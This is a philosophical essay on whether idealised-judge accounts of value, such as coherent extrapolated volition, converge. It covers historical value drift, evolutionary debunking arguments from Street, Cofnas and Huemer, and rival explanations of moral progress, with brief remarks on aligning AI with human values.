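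The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He compares utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible with those who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups are alike in body, upbringing and ways of thinking, and agree about most ordinary cases. But if they could redesign the universe, the first group would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith still thinks many people would make a fairly good world if they had that power, so imperfect convergence needn't be a disaster.

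### Whether past change was progress or drift

One justification for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that it should give similar results whether it starts from a twenty-first-century American or from Archimedes, the ancient Greek mathematician. In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it wrote that this seemed to assume that most change in values since Archimedes had been progress rather than drift. cousin_it asked what evidence there was for that, apart from our approval of our own values.

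One commenter pointed out that convergence doesn't require progress. Archimedes and the American might be equally far from the values they would both reach, and Archimedes might even be closer. That seems right, but anyone who extrapolates from living people still has to say what the intervening changes did to their starting point. Suppose we could measure the difference between ancestral and modern values on some question, and that idealisation multiplies it by *c*:

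I(M) − I(A) = *c* × (M − A)

If the original difference is 20 units and *c* is 0, idealisation removes it, and it doesn't matter how the values changed. If *c* is 0.1, 2 units remain. If *c* is 1.5, idealisation increases the difference to 30. Whenever *c* isn't zero, a modern judge inherits part of the historical change, and we need to know whether that change was an improvement or an accident. Nobody knows what *c* is, and it could differ from one value to another.

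A defender of progress replied to cousin_it that people have become much better at answering factual questions and use many of the same methods for moral ones. The defender argued that people should drop a value if it exists only because of an accident and their attachment to the status quo. cousin_it objected that this would let people discard every value with no direct link to reproductive fitness. Another commenter gave the example of a believer who knows he would worship a different god if he had grown up elsewhere, but is no less devoted.

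Other commenters thought that progress and drift were mixed. One argued that chance had affected people's evolved intuitions and the success of the cultures that trained them, and that the history of ethics doesn't show philosophers steadily approaching agreement. The defender of progress answered that a mixture could still be an improvement overall. The critic accepted this but noted a worry that, given enough time, drift could completely reverse what people aim for.

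One participant took the growth of the moral circle as evidence that values hadn't changed at random, but as only weak evidence that the change reflected some inevitable fact of human nature. Another suspected the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target round the holes. Values are so complicated that even a random change would probably have some simple description, and people whose values had changed that way would find the description appealing. Another suggestion was that people extend their concern to others when they have more to spare. The change would then have a predictable cause, but we would still have to decide whether to welcome it.

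The most promising argument for convergence in the discussion involved Gork, a caveman from 40,000 BC. Gork has much the same brain as a modern American, so the two may share underlying preferences even though they state very different moral principles. Critics answered that culture also shapes how people think, and that these built-in preferences might clash with the morals of both men. For instance, the preferences might not include compassion for people they had never met. If so, the two judges would agree only by dropping a value that many modern people care about a great deal.

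Convergence can also come from the procedure rather than the starting values. One commenter asked what the starting points contribute if Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee would all give the same result. A procedure that made everyone love eating bricks would make I(A) match I(M) perfectly. With convergence, the choice of starting point wouldn't affect the result, but we would still need a reason to trust the procedure.

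### Whether one judge can know very different lives

To compare a forager's life with a city dweller's, a judge would have to know what both are like from the inside. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argued that one person may be unable to do this. For example, if an Amish woman doesn't know what other ways of life are open to her, her experience depends partly on not knowing, and a judge who has already tried a hundred other lives can't experience hers the same way.

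The judge wouldn't necessarily learn what a person's life is like from reading a detailed report about her. He could live each life in turn, but memories of earlier lives would affect how he experienced later ones. He could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then have to hold them all in mind and compare them fairly, which may be impossible for anyone. If his ranking changed with the life he had just been thinking about, it would be unclear which ranking to accept. Sobel also worried that a perfectly informed judge might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

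In 1995, Connie Rosati raised the related problem that people need different personalities to appreciate different lives. Someone who could feel the full appeal of a warrior's life might be unable to appreciate a hermit's, and a judge who could appreciate both might be very unlike the person he is supposed to advise. Lonnie has an obvious reason to listen to someone who shares his wish to feel better and knows about dehydration, but less reason to listen to a version of himself who has become a stranger by acquiring hundreds of personalities.

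Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in 2013, as a partial answer, that several informed versions of a person could each understand some lives well and then settle their differences in a kind of parliament. No single mind would have to understand every life, but someone would have to choose the voting rules. A simpler reply is that many comparisons don't require complete knowledge. We don't need to know everything about a forager's life to know that it was better for her child to survive a fever. Sobel and Rosati's objections are much stronger against a complete ranking of lives than against a judgement like this one.

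Yudkowsky has a partial answer to Rosati. He thinks that, in everyday life, we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Lonnie, for example, would soon accept the advice to drink water. This keeps the judge recognisable, but it also limits how far the judge's values can differ from the person's present ones. A forager's values might have to change a great deal before the forager could have any view about factory farms.

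### Who decides how to idealise?

Carlsmith has also written about the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, which had been roughly his own best guess about ethics. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. The being says this is a little like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of puppies playing in the grass, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The being may have discovered something wonderful or gone badly wrong.

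A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no false claims or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. A version of her idealised self that has read the book will think it helped her see more clearly, while a version that hasn't may think it is brainwashing. On the view Carlsmith is examining, no independent truth about value determines which version is right.

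Facts alone may not be enough to pick the right procedure. Full information seems an obvious requirement, and it works well for Lonnie, who already wants to feel better and has mistaken the means. But it doesn't determine how much weight to give a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition, or the order in which the judge should learn things, which might affect the values he ends up with. Ten formative experiences can come in 3,628,800 different orders. We can again only hope that nearly all of them converge on the same values.

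Using people's actual preferences to choose the procedure has two problems. People may be as torn about procedures as they are about everything else. It would also make their preferences about procedures immune from criticism, although people can clearly get these wrong. For example, a man might favour a procedure that stopped him from ever hearing evidence against his religion or politics.

Using people's idealised preferences to choose the procedure for idealising them is circular, because we would have to idealise people before we could ask them how to do it. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win under the best voting system. Requiring that people approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much, since a skilful brainwasher can make his victims grateful.

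Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this circle by starting from a standard people already have. You can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the wiser person who results to improve the definition, and so on, using an available standard at each step. This wouldn't work for an invented word like "flongy", because you would need to know what "flongier" meant before you could ask how a flongier person would define it. The method is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but different first steps could still lead to different results. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable results, each best by its own criterion, and was content as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That may be reasonable for someone planning an emergency measure, but a standard for judging values needs to include an account of what "nice" means.

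Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the view makes people too passive. Someone who has full information and is wondering what to do is told to do whatever they would choose with full information. But they haven't chosen yet, so predicting their own choice won't help. Carlsmith thinks people partly create their values by choosing, and that no fact about a hypothetical self can do this for them. When a friend worried that his idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

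He still thinks idealisation is useful. It can correct mistakes about means, as it does for Lonnie. Many different idealised selves may also agree on some things. For example, he doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats. He sometimes imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere in time and see how his actions affect people. He would be inclined to listen if the ghost told him not to do something, but he would trust it less if it turned into a civilisation of minds he couldn't understand. He regards all these figures as possible advisers and thinks it is up to him which to trust.

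This more modest use of idealisation gives a fairly clear answer on contraception. A judge who started from most people's present values would probably approve of it. Many idealised foragers might too, since they would know how often infants used to die and how a closely spaced birth could harm a mother and her older child. A judge who started from the values of Pope Paul VI might still disagree, since he and his critics differed over values as well as facts.

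The choice of procedure can settle the question of national loyalty in advance. Firth's observer favours nobody, so he can't approve of putting one's own country first just because it is one's own. Lewis's procedure adds only imagination, so a patriot who had imagined every foreigner's life might still love her own country best. Likewise, a procedure that includes impartiality will widen the moral circle by design, whereas one that adds only information will widen it mainly for people who already care about suffering wherever it occurs.

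### Shared intuitions instead of an ideal judge

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay about AI, proposes doing without the idealised judge. It argues that nobody can be sure whether Yudkowsky's procedure would converge, or on what. It suggests defining human values as the moral intuitions that people share because they inherited much the same mental machinery. Researchers could study these intuitions as a branch of biology, and evolutionary theory might predict when the intuitions will misfire, for example in conditions unlike those in which they evolved.

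According to the essay, shared intuitions give only a rough partial ordering of outcomes, ranking some pairs but not others. Incest and an AI that kills everyone are clearly bad by these intuitions, and fairness is good. The intuitions give little or no guidance on subjects our ancestors never encountered, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons. Many complete sets of values would therefore be compatible with them.

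This proposal is more cautious than Yudkowsky's, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a mind far larger than a human one. But it may help least when people's values conflict, which is when they most want an answer. A reader commented that an account of what is good should at least allow you to make a decision, and that people's values conflict all the time. The essay's author replied that some disagreements might follow a shared rule. If people who grow up in dangerous times reliably care more about social cohesion than about freedom, that pattern could itself be part of human nature. Such a rule might explain why two people disagree, but it wouldn't tell them which policy to adopt.

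The reader also objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all humanity is recent and unusual. The author answered that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe. That is a good practical argument for cooperation, but not everyone intuitively sees the species that way, and the reader pointed out that technologically advanced groups are still destroying each other.

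The essay itself departs from shared intuitions when it discusses AI. It argues that an AI is a tool, like a beaver's dam, and that people shouldn't give moral weight to something that didn't evolve. It concedes that this feels exploitative to people today, but calls the feeling maladaptive and recommends ignoring it, as practical advice rather than a moral claim. The proposal therefore uses intuitions to define human values, but uses reproductive fitness to choose which intuitions to act on. By the same reasoning, a couple who feel nothing is wrong with stopping at two children should ignore that feeling too.

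## Judging by how the change came about

We could also look at how people came by the values they have now, whereas the verdict of an idealised judge depends on what they would come to value. Suppose two juries convict the same man, one after studying the evidence and the other after tossing a coin. Both may be right, but only the first verdict gives us a reason to think he is guilty. By this standard, a change in values is sound if it came from a process that responds to reasons, and drift if the process would have produced the new values whether or not they were correct.

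*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You now have no reason to hold the belief until you look it up, although it could still be true. One species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia. Philosophers call the pill explanation a debunking explanation because it accounts for the belief without giving any reason to think it correct.

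The words "whether or not they were correct" are hard to apply to values. If torturing people for fun is wrong, it is probably wrong in every possible situation, so we can't ask what people would have thought if it had been fine. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) therefore asks whether we need to assume that a moral belief is true to explain why people hold it. To explain why everyone in a street has put up an umbrella, for instance, we would normally assume that it is raining.

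### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this kind of reasoning against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anything people think or feel, even after reflection. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. It acted on simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its young, and these later shaped people's considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and our ethics would look very different.
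2. A realist has to say whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value.
3. If it didn't, selection acted like the wind and tides on a drifting boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat could get there only by luck, so most of our values are probably mistaken.
4. If it did, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who could recognise truths about value left more descendants.
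5. But there is a better explanation. People who felt that a favour called for a favour in return did well because they returned favours. The feeling connected a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it would have done so whether or not it was correct.
6. So the realist must either accept that most of our values are probably wrong or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

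Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, so there was no independent truth for selection to miss.

Street accepts that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But she points out that if selection distorted all our values, centuries of reflection may not have corrected them, because the values we use to test the others are as suspect as the rest.

Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the explanation in step 4 fail. David Enoch suggests instead that survival is usually good, so selection for attitudes that help us survive would tend to favour correct ones. He may be right, but "survival is good" is the kind of judgement that selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

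### Whether the starting point was sound

The dilemma casts doubt on ancestral values as well as on later changes to them. If selection would have made foragers favour their kin whether or not they had good reason to, that value fails the same test we apply to modern ones, and extending it faithfully to modern life wouldn't make it better justified. Street's own view doesn't restore the authority of ancestral values either. If reasons depend on attitudes, our attitudes may give us different reasons from the ones foragers had.

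Cofnas considers one way our moral tendencies could have come from a sound source. He thinks the innate ones came mainly from living under rules that bands deliberately made and enforced over hundreds of thousands of years. People who found the rules easy to keep did better and had more descendants. If the rule makers had worked out moral truths by reasoning, this process could have built those truths into human nature, though Cofnas thinks this probably didn't happen. But a band that agreed on a rule to stop bullies was at least responding to a problem its members understood, whereas our taste for sugar evolved without anyone understanding the problem it solved.

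Dale and Saad apply the doubt about human values to AI safety. Many proposals for making AI safe would have it act on human preferences, but if those preferences are badly mistaken, an AI that followed them perfectly could do great harm. Dale and Saad distinguish arguments against particular values, such as revenge or favouring our own species, from arguments against all values at once. They think arguments against all values are arguably the least plausible, because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs.

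Saying that morality depends on our attitudes doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and that someone who now thinks wasting food is always wrong would drop this belief on learning how it evolved. The facts about its evolution would then still count against the belief.

Dale and Saad also worry about overreaction. An AI that learned to discard favouritism towards one's own species might also discard loyalty to friends and family, because that loyalty has similar origins. They recommend building AIs that change their values too little rather than too much in response to such arguments, because the wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while even the right one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the existing values are correct.

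### Wider circles when threats recede

In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire. Some historians suspect he did it to get more taxpayers and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are willing to call such a change moral progress, but not "in the robust sense", which requires people to use or improve their moral capacities. They take the same view of the fall in Europe's murder rate, if it happened only because kings punished killers.

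Buchanan and Powell also have a theory of why moral circles widen, which Cofnas summarises. Strangers could bring an ancestral band disease, violence and competition for food, or trade and marriage partners. People therefore evolved to respond to signs of whether strangers would be harmful or beneficial. They care mainly about their own group when under threat, and become more inclusive when life is safe and prosperous.

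If people become more inclusive because they are safe, that seems to debunk the change, since being safe doesn't show that strangers deserve concern. But safety can also let people notice reasons for concern that fear had kept them from seeing. The theory can explain when people become more inclusive, but we still have to decide whether fear had been clouding their judgement or safety has made them careless.

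The theory also leaves some changes unexplained. Cofnas points out that men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what women wanted, not because men saw them as dangerous outsiders. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, notes that aristocrats oppressed everybody else even though they were usually the richest and most secure people in their societies.

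### Convergence on liberal values

Huemer thinks widening moral circles are part of a larger trend towards liberalism. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Over the last few centuries, most societies have moved in this direction on slavery, torture, war, democracy and votes for women.

He argues that genes can't explain such a rapid change, since American racists didn't suddenly start having fewer children in the 1960s. Local explanations aren't enough either. Abraham Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, but other countries abolished slavery too, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had pushed so many countries the same way on so many issues.

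Huemer compares this with science. The Iroquois thought that the continents formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back, and the ancient Egyptians thought that the earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. Astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about how the earth formed, because they have found evidence of what happened. Huemer concludes that societies are converging on liberalism because it is roughly correct. He adds that this convergence doesn't look like the result of a bias, since we would expect both evolution and culture to make people favour their own group.

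Cofnas replies that a common cause can explain the trend without moral truth. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or killed, and they push back when they can. He argues that foragers overthrew their dominant males long ago, that farming later produced rulers with armies, and that majorities have been slowly recovering their old freedom since. Wengrow and Graeber argue that Upper Palaeolithic societies were flexible, so the distant past is less certain than he suggests. But peasants plausibly disliked being beaten before they had read any philosophy.

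Self-interest alone wouldn't lead people to free others, so Cofnas adds other causes. People tend to sympathise with those they meet, and they become more sensitive to violence as they see less of it. One group's success can also inspire another. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists hadn't already applied this principle to slaves if they had recognised its truth. He thinks that they, like Bett, were mostly concerned with their own freedom.

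This seems right about why she sued, but a selfish motive for making an argument doesn't make the argument bad. She pointed out a real conflict between what the constitution said and what the state allowed. Cofnas claims only that convergence supports neither realism nor its rivals, which is hard to dispute.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further, arguing that the history fits antirealism better. According to Cofnas, Hopster thinks that societies which trade and exchange information share values, and that those values are liberal partly by accident. If so, these societies are not the independent cultures that Schwitzgebel's survey would need.

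### Progress without moral facts

Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, thinks people in different cultures have shared basic values all along, so there is no convergence for realism to explain. He still believes in moral progress, and argues that social change tends to produce it. Scientific discoveries discredit prejudices, social movements demand equality, and people try new ways of living that show the old rules were unnecessary. Institutions such as laws then preserve what people have learned, so each generation doesn't have to relearn it.

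The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives a similar account in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks our ancestors cared about one another enough to live together but not enough to do so peacefully, and made rules to deal with the resulting conflicts. In his view, ethics is a kind of social technology, and it improves when it solves its problems better. A doctor can make progress against a disease without having an idea of perfect health, and Kitcher thinks people can likewise make ethical progress without moral facts to discover.

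On these accounts, a process can be sound if it responds to problems, even though there are no independent moral truths. But people disagree about what counts as a problem. Slave owners, for example, saw it as a problem that slaves ran away. In later work, Kitcher answers that everyone affected should take part in a well-informed discussion in which they try to understand one another. This would give the slaves a voice, but only because it already treats their interests as worth considering. Sauer similarly writes of "the types of moral progress that we want to see happening", such as less discrimination. His mechanisms may well explain how such changes happen, but we need some values of our own to call the changes improvements.

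### Rival causes of the three changes

Economists often attribute smaller families to prosperity. When wages rise, parents give up more pay for each hour they spend with a child, and when good jobs require schooling, each child needs support for longer. A couple who stop at two children for these reasons are responding to their circumstances, and their values may not have changed.

But people also copy one another. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that Brazilian women had fewer children in places that could receive the Globo television network. Most of the leading women in its soap operas had one child or none. Viewers may have learned that small families can be happy, which is a reason to want one, or they may only have imitated people they admired. If they were only imitating, soap operas whose admired characters had many children might have had the opposite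 effect.

Argument and contact with strangers are more promising causes of wider moral circles. Abolitionists distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships, which showed people facts they could otherwise ignore. Meeting foreigners can also correct false beliefs about them. But sympathy depends partly on appearance, so people tend to feel more of it for a puppy than for a pig. Contact also can't be the whole explanation, because concern for farm animals has grown even though most people in rich countries meet fewer live pigs than their great-grandparents did.

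State schooling is the least reassuring cause of national loyalty, because it would produce that loyalty whether or not the country deserved it. Alsace, on the border between France and Germany, changed hands four times between 1871 and 1945, and a child there learned to love whichever country ran the school. Even if the schools were all teaching one rule, to be loyal to the state you live in, that rule was not sound, because from 1940 it would have required loyalty to the Nazis.

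War is a more mixed cause. People who face an invasion depend on one another, so they have a reason to stand together. But they may feel the same bond when their own government started the war.

All three changes probably had several causes, and nobody knows how much each contributed. The causes also differ from person to person. One patriot may have thought carefully about what he owes his fellow citizens, while his neighbour has never questioned what he learned at school. Someone using this standard could therefore approve of one man's loyalty and not the other's, even though both men would fight for the same country.

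### Which processes to trust

To use this standard, we have to know which processes respond to reasons, and our answer tends to depend on what we already value. Cofnas argues that empathy doesn't track moral truth, because it evolved to make us help relatives and people who might return the favour. Colin Marshall, whom he cites, thinks empathising with slaves is a way of perceiving that slavery is wrong.

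The same difficulty arises with our growing sensitivity to violence. Medieval crowds who watched people burn may have been numb to something terrible, or we may be squeamish about something they judged correctly. The psychology fits both descriptions, and we prefer the first because we already think burning people is wrong.

Buchanan and Powell try to identify the conditions that make moral judgements more reliable. People need good information, open discussion that doesn't exclude any point of view, knowledge of how norms have changed before, and protection against known biases. Great inequality is one source of bias. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of a French noblewoman who, partway through an affectionate letter to her daughter, mentioned that the leader of a local tax protest had been tortured to death. She thought this a fine example that would teach people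 not to throw stones into the governors' gardens.

Most of us would say that her position had blinded her. She might have answered that peasants had too much at stake to judge taxes fairly. Buchanan and Powell have evidence for their view, since inequality can hide facts. If women can't go to school, few of them will show what they could have learned, and men will take this as proof that women can't learn. But then people may need to grant some equal rights before they can judge well whether equal rights are an improvement, and someone who opposed those rights would be unlikely to agree to grant them first.

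A natural reply is to rely only on general marks of good reasoning, such as factual accuracy, consistency and freedom from coercion. These are less partisan than a list of liberal values, because people with very different values use them to find a lost cow or settle a debt.

Factual accuracy is the easiest to defend. A forager who was wrong about where the leopard was might have died before having children, so we have to mention real leopards to explain why people evolved to notice them. The Harvard seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, that her argument would also make our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. If so, even the marks of good reasoning would depend on us. The leopard example gives some grounds for trusting our eyes, but not for expecting accurate information to lead people to the same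 values, since the noblewoman knew exactly what had happened to the protester.

A society can resolve a conflict between principle and practice by changing either one. Bett's case helped bring practice in Massachusetts into line with the state's principle. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, removed a similar conflict by rejecting the principle. He said the founders had been wrong to think the races equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. His claims about race were false, so his view can be faulted for inaccuracy but not for inconsistency. But a slave owner who simply denied that other people's freedom mattered could have been both accurate and consistent.

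Requiring freedom from coercion rules out values that people profess only out of fear, since a threat isn't evidence. The requirement is less useful for judging how people first acquire their values, because nearly everyone learns them in childhood from adults they can't easily refuse. This is as true of kindness as of patriotism. We could ask instead whether the adults later let the child question what they taught. Many schools in Alsace and many loving families would have failed that test.
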